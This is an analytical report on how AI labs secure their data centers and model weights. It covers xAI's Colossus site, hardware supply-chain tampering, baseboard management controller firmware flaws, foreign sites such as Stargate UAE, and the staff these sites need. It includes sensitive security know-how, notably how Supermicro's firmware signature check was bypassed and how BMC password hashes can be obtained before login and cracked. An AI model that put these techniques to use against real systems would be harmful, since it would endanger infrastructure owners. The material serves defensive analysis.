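| Break-in tests | Serious flaws still open when the site doubled | Fixes made and tested again |

Anthropic had good reason to ask for records like these before renting the site. Its decision to rent is mild evidence that it found nothing alarming, or that SpaceX agreed to fix what it found. The evidence is only mild because Anthropic was so short of computing power that it might have accepted a site it would otherwise have refused.

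The answer matters beyond one building because SpaceX is repeating the method. It bought a warehouse in Southaven for a third data center, called Macrohardrr, and announced another in Memphis in July. Data Center Frontier describes the approach as a repeatable factory model that fills existing industrial buildings with standard racks. If the first site had a flaw in how it handled contractors or network access, the later ones could have it too. They could equally benefit from what xAI's engineers learned in Memphis.

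### How much one company can show

xAI differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in too many ways for a clean comparison. It was about a year old when it built Colossus, its owner put speed first, and it now belongs to a rocket company. If its security were poor, any of these could be the reason. The leaked keys, exposed chats and alleged theft of documents also resemble failures at companies that rent their machines or run far more mature sites, so they are no argument for leaving the work to a hyperscaler.

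A company's habits matter more when it runs its own site. A careless lab that rents from a hyperscaler can still mishandle its own passwords and code, but the hyperscaler checks the firmware and secures the loading docks. At Colossus, xAI is responsible for both, and it has twice let an employee change Grok's instructions. That record is relevant to the site's security, but only as indirect evidence.

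The absence of a known theft is weak evidence in xAI's favor. Suppose a badly run site had a 20% chance of losing its weights in any year, and a well-run one 5%. The chance of no theft in two years would be 64% at the bad site and 90% at the good one. If half of all thefts went unnoticed, the chance of no known theft would be 81% and 95%. An observer who was initially undecided should therefore be only slightly more inclined to think the site is well run.

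The conditions of the test have also changed. xAI ran Colossus for its own models from September 2024 until May 2026, but SpaceX now runs it for a competitor. That customer can demand inspections, and SpaceX would lose a contract worth billions after a theft. Both could make the site safer than it was when xAI answered only to itself, so a good security record from now on may be partly due to the customer.

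## Where the servers and chips come from

A site with careful guards and loyal staff can still be unsafe if somebody altered the servers before they arrived. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports that xAI bought the first servers for Colossus from Dell and Supermicro. Both are OEMs, companies that make complete servers and sell them to the data center's owner. Hyperscalers design many of their own servers, so a lab that leaves the cloud and buys from an OEM usually knows less about what is inside its machines than a hyperscaler does. The lab can inspect the servers on delivery but can't check everything.

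### Six chances to tamper

The first servers at Colossus each held eight Nvidia accelerators. Six groups of people handle such a server or its parts between the chip factory and the end of its working life.

| Who handles it | Chance to tamper | What hinders the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory, usually in Taiwan | Add a hidden circuit to a chip | Needs rare skills, and the chip could go to any customer |
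| Board assembler | Swap a part, or alter the firmware stored on the board | Later tests may reveal the change |
| OEM | Load altered firmware, or steal the key that signs updates | Colleagues and the OEM's own checks |
| Shipper | Open the crate and change a part | Seals, and little time |
| Installer | Attach a device, or leave a factory password in place | Cameras and supervisors |
| Repair technician | Fit a doctored replacement part | Supervision, if somebody watches every repair |

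Someone who alters a chip at the factory can't easily steer it to a particular lab. Targeting a lab gets easier as the server moves closer to its buyer. An OEM's staff know who placed a large order, and Supermicro even advertised xAI's order by sponsoring Kennedy's article *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, which names both xAI and Memphis. A hyperscaler's ordinary servers are harder to target, because any one of them may never hold a frontier model. Clusters that a hyperscaler builds for a single lab, such as Amazon's Project Rainier, don't have this advantage.

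### The management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use for remote repairs, is probably the easiest part of a server to turn against its owner. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) describes it as a separate computer with its own memory, storage and copy of Linux. It starts as soon as the server has electricity, before the main processors do, and keeps running after they shut down. With one login, an intruder can use the server's keyboard and screen, switch the power on and off, replace firmware, and start the machine from a disk image of their choosing.

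With that login, an attacker could start the server with an altered operating system and wait for the lab to load a model. If the lab uses attestation, it might detect the change before releasing its key. With some controllers, the attacker would not need to alter the operating system. HPE's iLO 4, an older BMC, can read part of the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019 researchers used this access to recover the keys of the NotPetya malware from a locked machine. According to Moore, reading memory this way is harder on Supermicro's boards, and the server's own settings can block it.

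Altered BMC firmware survives a disk replacement because it is stored on a separate memory chip. A firmware update may not remove it either, because the controller itself installs the update and reports the result. The iLOBleed malware, which researchers found on HPE controllers in 2021, remained in place by reporting updates as installed without installing them.

### Accidental flaws in the firmware

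Most of the public evidence concerns mistakes by server makers. An attacker can exploit these without ever having touched the hardware.

#### Supermicro's signature check

Supermicro's controllers check a digital signature before installing new firmware, so that only Supermicro can change it. A table in the firmware file lists the parts that the signature covers. An attacker could move those parts into unused space, put malicious code where they had been, and add a new table pointing to their new location. The controller would then check the genuine code but run the malicious code.

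Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025, but Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that September that his company, Binarly, could get around it. Binarly defeated the next fix as well. In January 2026 Supermicro released a third round, which Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, judged sound after reviewing the code. He still criticized Supermicro for keeping its old signing keys and for running the new checks in a less protected part of the controller on one of the two boards he examined. An attacker who already had full control of that controller could bypass the checks on that board.

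Supermicro said the flaws affected "select" boards, and no public evidence shows whether the boards at Colossus were among them. If they were, xAI relied on a broken check for about 16 months after it started training there. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record of one of the flaws, includes a government assessment that a successful attacker would gain total control, though nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw.

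#### Missing and guessable passwords

In August 2026 Moore presented 123 confirmed flaws in the products of 31 makers, including 12 in Dell's and nine in Supermicro's. An attacker needs a valid login to use most of them, but four sequences of flaws work without one. Moore also examined a sample of about 130,000 devices on companies' internal networks, nearly all of them BMCs. Before his work, an intruder could have taken control of 8% of them without a password. The new flaws raised that to 29%.

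Moore co-founded runZero, which sells software for finding such devices, so he benefits when companies worry about them. His sample also came from ordinary company networks, and AI clusters may be more or less secure. But expensive machines don't necessarily get more care. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that some of the exposed controllers managed a million dollars' worth of AI chips and could be reached through a web page that required no password.

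A factory-set password can be almost as bad as none. Supermicro now gives each server a random password of ten capital letters, printed on a sticker. But many BMCs still use a 2004 protocol that gives anyone who asks a scrambled version of the password without logging in. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that eight graphics chips could then try all 141 trillion possible passwords in about an hour. Researchers recovered two such passwords from an American company that rents out AI servers. Whoever installed those machines had apparently never changed the passwords, and had left the BMCs open to the internet.

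#### Flaws that attackers have used

In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in MegaRAC to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting (CISA, 2025). MegaRAC is BMC software that the company AMI supplies to many server makers, and the flaw lets an intruder in without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that this was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells protection against such attacks, but CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of real attacks. Its alert didn't identify the attackers or victims.

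Criminals have used BMCs for years, mostly for ransom or destruction. The iLOBleed malware could wipe a server's disks on command. None of the publicly known cases involved an AI lab or stolen weights. Other serious flaws became public before any known attacks used them. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) describes one in Cisco's servers that let an outsider change the administrator's password without logging in. Cisco fixed it in April 2026.

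### The 2018 claim of implanted chips

There is much less evidence of deliberate implants than of programming mistakes. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had placed tiny spy chips on Supermicro's circuit boards during manufacture in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who examined a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and expanded on it in 2021. Eight years after the first article, nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. If thousands of boards had contained them, a security researcher would probably have found one and publicized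 it by now. Bloomberg's reporting is therefore poor evidence that this attack happened, though engineers broadly agree that it is possible.

There is better evidence of tampering during shipment. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2014 describe US National Security Agency staff intercepting crates of network equipment, installing implants and sending the crates on to their buyers. A spy agency that wants a lab's weights could do the same to a server. It might not bother, because a flaw like the ones in Supermicro's firmware check could give similar control without anyone opening a crate.

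### Servers smuggled to China

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China, in breach of export rules. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, the servers, often assembled in the United States, allegedly went first to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia, and on to China in unmarked boxes.

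The manufacturer sent auditors to check on the Southeast Asian company. According to the indictment, the men filled a warehouse with nonworking dummy servers (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Cameras recorded people removing labels with hair dryers, then sticking serial numbers on the dummies. Instead of inspecting the servers, one auditor allegedly enjoyed entertainment at the company's expense and received photos and videos of the dummies.

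One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw denies the charges. The indictment doesn't name Supermicro, which put Liaw on leave and says it is cooperating. But the sums were hard to overlook. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company supplied one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025.

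These servers went to forbidden buyers, and the charges don't allege that anyone altered machines on their way to an American lab. But the case is still relevant to a lab's own deliveries. If people with a hair dryer can put a real server's serial number on a dummy, they can also put one on a real server with altered firmware, and a lab that checks deliveries only by scanning the stickers wouldn't detect the change.

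### What a hyperscaler knows about its boards

A company that designs its own circuit board knows every part that should be on it, so it can compare a finished board with the plans and investigate anything extra. A lab that buys a standard server doesn't normally have those plans. It can compare one board with another from the same factory, but this won't reveal an alteration if both boards were altered in the same way.

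Amazon and Google also add their own security chips, while an OEM's customer gets whatever protection the OEM has built in. But a customer that orders thousands of servers can demand much more than the standard product. xAI's orders were large enough for it to do so, but it isn't known whether it did.

Hyperscalers are also exposed to firmware flaws. According to Network World, Google and other hyperscalers use OpenBMC, open-source firmware that also runs on Nvidia's BlueField network cards and Supermicro's newest servers. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical login flaws in OpenBMC. In one, an intruder requests a level of access that doesn't exist, and the controller checks the login against a default key in its own code instead of the user's password.

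Hyperscalers and OEM customers can differ in how exposed they are even when they use the same code. Google has the source code and the engineers to repair a flaw the same day, while an OEM's customer has to wait for the OEM if the flaw is in its private firmware. A large lab could get closer to Google's position by insisting on OpenBMC and hiring people to maintain it.

### Checks a lab can make, and what they miss

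**Signed component lists.** Some OEMs list each server's parts at the factory and sign the list. Dell sells this as an option. On delivery, the buyer runs a program that compares the list with the parts the server reports. This makes it harder to swap a network card in transit, since the new card must also report the old card's identity. But the program can't detect a part that doesn't report itself, such as a spy chip soldered between two others. And because the list is made at the OEM's factory, it can't reveal anything the board assembler did earlier.

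**Firmware measured at start-up.** A server can fingerprint each piece of firmware before running it and store the result where later programs can't change it. The lab then compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions, as in attestation. A match shows only that the firmware is the maker's, so a version with an undiscovered flaw will pass. The measurement also has to cover the code that will run. Supermicro's signature check didn't, and on one board Binarly's altered code ran even with the hardware root of trust (the component whose checks all the others depend on) switched on.

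Anyone can look for mistakes in an open-source root of trust such as Caliptra, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a factory built the chip to that design. Caliptra also covers only the chip it is part of, and a server contains many others. The H100 accelerators in the first stage of Colossus came out before Caliptra's design was ready.

**Sampling and teardown.** A lab can take some servers apart, X-ray the boards and read the firmware directly from the memory chips. This is the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on information the server reports about itself. How well it works depends on how many servers the attacker altered. The first stage of Colossus had about 12,500 servers, so a random sample of 300 would cover 2.4% of them.

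| Servers the attacker altered | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 125 (1% of the total) | 95% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.4% |

Sampling would therefore probably catch a factory that altered many boards, but not a shipper who altered one crate. One altered server may be enough for a thief, because eight accelerators can hold a complete copy of many models, and a server with access to the storage network might reach the checkpoints. The figures in the table also depend on inspectors recognizing an alteration when they see one, which is difficult without the plans.

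Moore's project suggests that labs could examine much more firmware themselves. He used AI models to analyze 282 versions of firmware from 40 makers, using 38 billion tokens in one month. The models produced hundreds of leads, but people still had to test them, and most were wrong or already known. A frontier lab has plenty of computing power and some of the best models for this work, so it could examine every version before installing it. Attackers can also use models this way, which makes an old unpatched controller more dangerous than it used to be.

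**Vetted repair.** Every repair undoes some of the earlier checks. When a technician replaces a part, somebody has to update the component list, and if that person is dishonest, they could approve a doctored part. The BMC won't catch it because, as Moore explains, it requests descriptions from the network card, the power supply and the accelerator board and accepts the replies without verifying their source. A counterfeit part could exploit a flaw in how the BMC reads those replies. A lab can reduce the risk by buying spare parts along with the servers, testing them in advance, and having one person fit a part while another approves it.

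runZero advises owners to keep BMCs off the internet and on a separate management network. Network World adds that each BMC should have its own cable and password, and that owners should disable the channel that lets the main operating system command the BMC without logging in. These steps cost little and help against both mistakes and implants, because a hidden program is of limited use if it can't receive commands or send anything out. The program could still try to take over the main system and use the ordinary network, so the lab has to limit outgoing traffic there too.

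A lab that runs its own site can isolate every controller from the first day, while a lab that rents has to rely on its host to do it. Hyperscalers are ahead in hardware design, but neoclouds mostly buy from the same OEMs as the labs.

### What the labs disclose

None of the three labs has published a detailed account of how it inspects the servers it receives. xAI's risk framework doesn't specifically address firmware or deliveries, and Anthropic hasn't described how it would check that its hardware supply chain is secure. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI asked the industry for accelerators that can prove their identity cryptographically, so that a lab could encrypt weights for particular chips. The post did not describe any inspections by OpenAI.

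The labs may inspect more than they disclose, but companies can publish results without telling attackers which tests to expect. NVIDIA published an analysis in which its own security team took apart a widely used BMC firmware package without the source code, found 18 flaws and wrote nine working attacks. CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents computing to Anthropic, also tests what it buys. ZeroPath credits CoreWeave's red team with finding a flaw in Supermicro's controllers that Supermicro fixed in June 2026. An attacker who already had an administrator's login could have used the flaw to take over the controller permanently. At least one of Anthropic's newer suppliers can therefore find such problems, but one published flaw doesn't show how many servers it examines or how often.

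### Custom chips and American assembly

OpenAI is developing its own accelerators with Broadcom. A lab that designs a chip knows what should be in it, can choose its root of trust, and doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to add a protection. But OpenAI still depends on Broadcom's engineers and on a factory that is probably in Taiwan. Fewer outsiders will study a chip that only one company uses, so flaws may go unnoticed for longer. The chip will also go into a server with a BMC, network cards and power supplies from other companies, and most of the known problems are in those parts.

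Designing the whole server would help more. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to design data center racks and make important parts of them in the United States. If OpenAI's engineers get complete plans for the boards, they will be able to check delivered boards against their designs, as a hyperscaler can.

Assembly in the United States has more modest benefits. It shortens the journey to the data center, and a lab can visit the factory without notice and station its own inspectors there. But many of the parts still come from Asia. In the smuggling case, prosecutors say that a co-founder of a California company helped divert its servers, many of which were assembled in the United States.

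## Sites outside the United States

Even if a lab inspects every server, the security of its weights also depends on the country where the servers are. At a site abroad, another government has power over the landlord, the guards and the technicians, and it can change the law after the lab has moved in. The most important case is Stargate UAE, OpenAI's largest foreign project. Iran attacked the UAE with missiles and drones in 2026.

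### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). It is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus led by G42, an Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

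When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The data center company Khazna is constructing the buildings and will hand over finished capacity to customers, so it is probably the facility operator. If the 2025 plan still holds, OpenAI and Oracle will share the role of system operator. It is unclear who will own the chips.

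OpenAI may not yet have committed to the site. *OpenAI freezes mega-deal for Abu Dhabi data center* (Fakti.bg) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that OpenAI had not signed a lease for its 1-gigawatt share, which is about 20% of the campus and all of Stargate UAE. The Journal's sources blamed the delay on the danger of attack. OpenAI told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi, but they concern energy, investment and government services.

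Construction continued through the war. In August a Khazna executive told the Khaleej Times that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that customers would receive them before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). By October this first phase was almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Neither article reports any computing there. Stargate UAE therefore had at most 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned campus, ready at the start of December 2026.

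It is also uncertain whether OpenAI will keep its best models there. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced AI models. This suggests that frontier weights will be in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE would hardly need a gigawatt for those connections if the models ran elsewhere. But OpenAI did not name any models in its reply to Reuters or in its November statements to the Emirati state news agency (WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026)).

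### The export conditions

The UAE can't get Nvidia's best chips without American permission. Until July 2026, even American companies needed a Commerce Department license to send chips to their own data centers there, and getting one could take months, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then relaxed the requirement in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

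A legal summary, Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, lists who can now receive the chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies
- G42 and its cloud division, Core42, for 270 days
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every user of the chips has this approval. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the press overstated the change, because the government still has to approve recipients by name. Anthropic is not on the list of approved recipients, so it would need a license to put its own chips in the UAE.

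G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless it becomes a "U.S. company" or the Commerce Department renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts said they had never seen such a condition and didn't know how G42 could meet it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. The difference matters for model weights because registration alone would leave the same people in charge of the buildings, while American majority owners could replace those people. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become mostly American-owned.

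### Other campuses abroad

Labs have planned several other foreign sites. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* (2025) lists the sizes and developers of the Norwegian and Argentine Stargate projects. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which cites the Financial Times, covers the news about Norway and Britain.

| Site | Planned size | Developer | Last reported status |
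|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Norway, near Narvik | 230 megawatts, later up to 520 | Nscale and Aker | Microsoft took over the lease; OpenAI will rent computing there from Microsoft |
| Stargate UK | Not in these sources | Nscale | On hold |
| Stargate Argentina, Patagonia | Up to 500 megawatts | Sur Energy | Letter of intent in 2025, for use after 2027 |
| Anthropic's Norwegian capacity | 133 megawatts | Volta | Six-year contract |

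OpenAI would have relied on Nscale, a neocloud, to run the site in Norway, but with Microsoft's arrival it will have to trust both companies. It will gain a hyperscaler's security staff, although Microsoft's security record is the weakest of the three.

OpenAI blamed regulation and energy prices for the pause in its British project. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that only OpenAI's access to finance had changed. The project had not advanced far enough to test anyone's security. Stan (*OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't visit a key site before announcing the project, and that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard at the planned location.

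xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia in November 2025 with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. It is unclear how far that plan has progressed. Its approval to receive chips in the UAE, which Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also reports, doesn't mean that it has a site there.

### What a foreign government can do

#### Legal orders

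A government can order a company on its territory to admit officials or hand over disks, and it may forbid the company to tell its customer. The United States, Britain and Norway can issue such orders too, but a lab can challenge them in independent courts. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser controls the company leading the project, so the landlord might let officials in or give them disks without an order.

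An order to hand over the weights works only if its recipient can access them. If OpenAI kept its encryption keys in the United States, Khazna could hand over only encrypted disks, but an administrator in Abu Dhabi who controlled the firmware could hand over much more. OpenAI could reduce this risk by administering the servers from the United States, although that would make the connection between the two countries a target for hackers.

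There is no public evidence that Emirati officials have sought any lab's weights. Doing so would risk the supply of chips that their AI plans depend on, which should deter them for as long as they need new chips.

#### Pressure on local staff

A host state can also put pressure on the people who work at the site. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners, and their right to stay usually depends on having a job there. Someone who would refuse a bribe might give in to a threat of arrest or deportation, especially if their family lives in the country.

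Requiring two people to approve any access to weights offers less protection when both are in the same country, because its security service can pressure both of them. A lab can require the second approval to come from someone in another country. This protects against unauthorized access through software, but an approver in California can't stop a technician in Abu Dhabi from opening a server.

#### Seizure

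In a serious dispute, the host state could take over the building. The lab could then destroy its keys from abroad, but servers already running would still have the decrypted weights in memory. The state could keep the power on while specialists tried to read the weights.

To prevent this, the lab could program its servers to shut down if they lose contact with a key service at home for more than, say, ten minutes. But a damaged undersea cable would then also shut down the whole site. Emirati agencies that depend on the models would lose them in a crisis, so the host might reject a shutdown switch.

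#### Ties to other countries

In exchange for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites. American officials want to keep chips away from Chinese users, but a lab also has to check whether anyone at its site still works with a Chinese company, uses its equipment or owes it a favor. An agreement between governments doesn't show whether each contractor has such ties.

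The host may also become an investor. Lee reports that funds in the region are discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 to $30 billion. A state that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if a rival stole the company's models, so it would have a reason to guard them. But OpenAI would find it harder to refuse requests from a government that was both its host and its shareholder.

#### Military attack

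The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power outages and water damage from firefighting (AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026)).

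Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, and extra traffic strained the third (Halverson, *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*). The sites in both countries were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Tangermann, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions model weights.

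Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, but nobody has reported a strike on it. On April 3 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that showed the site's location and promised "complete and utter annihilation" of technology companies in the region with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iranian infrastructure (IBTimes UK, *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted. Khazna says all its existing data centers kept running. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 30 Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, again threatened such sites if American strikes resume.

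A drone strike on a data center wouldn't destroy a model that the lab has copied elsewhere, but it could expose the weights to theft afterwards. Firefighters and emergency contractors enter through broken walls, cameras have no power, and guards may have fled. Someone then has to account for every disk in the wreckage. The lab may also need to move its work to other sites within hours, and administrators in a hurry tend to grant each other broad access. Encrypting the disks and storing the keys abroad would prevent most of the harm, provided nobody suspends these protections to speed up the recovery.

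The UAE is revising its plans for the campus in response. Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of data centers across the country instead of one large campus, and officials are considering air defenses and underground halls. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading out the data centers would limit the damage from any one strike, but each location would need its own guards, technicians and long-distance links, so a thief would have more places to try. Underground halls would suit a lab better because they protect against drones and can have very few entrances.

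### Missing chips and stolen weights

American export rules for the UAE deal mainly with diversion, meaning that chips reach a forbidden buyer or user. Diverting a thousand servers requires trucking them away, and an inspector can count the ones that remain. Inspectors can fail, and dummy servers were allegedly used to deceive them in the Supermicro smuggling case, but a careful inspector can discover that a server is missing.

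Copying model weights doesn't remove any chips, so a data center could pass every inspection for chip diversion after its most valuable model has been stolen. Chips can also be stolen without exposing the weights, since an encrypted model stays safe when someone takes the server that stored it. A list of approved processors helps against both weight theft and chip diversion, partly because it reveals when a diverted machine stops reporting.

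Governments also have different remedies for chip diversion and model theft. The US government can respond to diversion by stopping further deliveries, and the diverted chips will be out of date within a few years. A stolen model also becomes outdated eventually, but until then whoever holds it can copy it any number of times.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. The conditions Mondaq describes for the UAE cover chips, military goods and other technology, but none sets a security standard for model weights. The US and UAE governments may have agreed on one privately. If they did not, OpenAI could meet every condition on its chips and still run its newest model on servers that someone else administers.

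### Should only American hyperscalers run these sites?

Some Americans who favor a hard line on China argued in 2025 that sending chips to the UAE could hurt the United States in the AI race. The strictest response would be to allow exports only to sites run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These companies answer to American courts and could lose large government contracts if chips disappeared. They also have the start-up checks and limited logins that protect weights from individual administrators. A newly approved Emirati company would have to develop comparable controls, and American officials would have less power to punish it for a failure.

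Critics also doubt that security alone decided the current policy. According to the Journal, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. If the critics are right, G42's place on the approved list is poor evidence that officials found it safe.

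The Commerce Department justified the new status by citing the US military partnership with the UAE and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it has substantial American ties and complies with all applicable requirements. The company may resist becoming an American company, because Emirati leaders want a national company that can compete at the frontier.

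OpenAI's regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, gave WAM a broader justification, saying that OpenAI wants to distribute the benefits of AI as widely as possible and that this takes computing and energy. Labs could also object more specifically that a hyperscaler-only rule would place all overseas copies of their weights with companies that develop competing models.

The proposal is stronger for chips than for weights. A hyperscaler keeps good records of its hardware wherever it operates, but its foreign sites still depend on local guards and local law. American ownership also made a site a target in the 2026 war, and the buildings that Iran damaged belonged to a hyperscaler. To protect weights, officials could instead attach conditions to the work, requiring that a company outside the host state's control administer the servers, that the keys stay abroad, and that the lab receive its own entry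 records. G42 could still own a site that met these conditions.

### Which models to send abroad

The safest choice is to keep the weights in the United States and serve foreign users from there. The distance adds little delay. Abu Dhabi is about 11,300 kilometers from Washington, and light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. Even if the cable route were 50% longer than that, a question and its answer would spend only about 170 milliseconds in transit, while a large model often takes several seconds to write its answer. But the lab would lose the cheap energy, available land and quick permits that draw companies to the Gulf, and it would need more capacity in the United States, where it already has too little. Some governments also want their citizens' data to stay in the country.

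Sending only older models would satisfy those governments and use the foreign capacity, but it would disappoint customers who expect the newest one. Many companies publish their models' weights, so a lab deciding what is safe to send should check whether a thief could already download a model of similar ability for free, rather than go by age alone. If so, a theft would give a criminal or a foreign army little new ability. It could still show a competitor how the lab designs its models, so the lab should wait longer before sending one with an unusual architecture.

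With confidential computing, which protects the weights in hardware, a lab could send its newest model abroad as well. But this would not reliably stop the host state, because a government that controls the site's landlord can easily arrange a physical attack like TEE.fail. Until processors can resist such attacks, the model's security will depend on the people who guard the machine room.

Which models a lab should run abroad depends on the country. In Norway, where the courts are independent and there is no war, a lab could reasonably run its newest released model on protected hardware if it also controlled access to the machines. In Abu Dhabi, it would do better to run only models that have free equivalents and use servers in the United States to answer requests for newer ones. Unreleased models should stay out of both countries because no customer there needs them yet. If OpenAI still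 has no lease in Abu Dhabi, it can refuse to sign one unless its own staff are allowed to work in the machine rooms.

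## Whether labs and their new partners can run sites securely

To put its own staff in the machine rooms in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would need people who know how to run them. A common objection to lab-run sites is that labs have too few such people, so a lab that leaves a hyperscaler replaces experienced operators with beginners. The objection also applies to the neoclouds, which will supply much of the staff at the new sites. The objection is partly right about Anthropic. The company has recruited people with long experience of building data centers, but it added data center security to its public goals only in October 2026, the month it told investors that its first dedicated facility was running.

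### The jobs that come with a building

A lab that leaves a hyperscaler takes over work that its engineers may never have noticed.

| Job | What it takes | Where a new operator may slip |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | People watching cameras, entry records and network traffic at all hours | They haven't learned which alarms matter |
| Patching | Fixes for every server, management controller and network switch | It postpones fixes that would interrupt training |
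| Vetting | Checks on employees and contractors, repeated over the years | Subcontractors start before their checks are complete |
| Guarding | Staff at every entrance, including the loading dock | Guards wave through people they recognize |
| Repairs | A second person beside every opened machine | Nobody is free at 3 a.m. |
| Incident response | Cutting off an intruder, saving the evidence, changing the keys | Nobody has rehearsed it |
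| Removing access | Canceling badges and accounts when people leave | Contractors' accounts stay open |

Some of this work must be staffed around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of them after holidays, illness and training, so each post takes about five people. A monitoring desk needs ten, because a second person must be on shift to approve riskier commands, and ten guard posts need about fifty. A company with many sites can monitor them all from one desk, which favors hyperscalers, but every site needs its own guards.

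Patching takes machine time as well as labor. At the price in SpaceX's June prospectus, $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, each chip costs Anthropic about $5.30 an hour. Stopping a training run on 100,000 chips for an hour to update firmware would therefore cost about $530,000. A hyperscaler running the same cluster would lose as much. The difference between operators is whether the security team can insist on the update when the researchers want to keep training.

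### The people the labs have hired

Anthropic hired Tim Hughes from the data center developer Stack Infrastructure, and Brett Rogers, who had spent six years building data centers at Google. Winnie Leung, who has more than 20 years of experience at Google, was already on the team, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure*. All three should know how to lay out a loading dock and choose a contractor. But Anthropic also needs people with a different skill, writing the tools that let an engineer repair a server without logging in to it.

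Anthropic has been advertising for some of those people. Its job advertisement *Platform Hardware Security* seeks an engineer for "bare-metal infrastructure", meaning servers with no cloud provider's software underneath the lab's own. The work includes firmware, attestation and the programs that start the operating system. The advertisement is the best public evidence that Anthropic intends to be the system operator on at least some machines, though it doesn't name the sites. It also suggests that the team was still incomplete.

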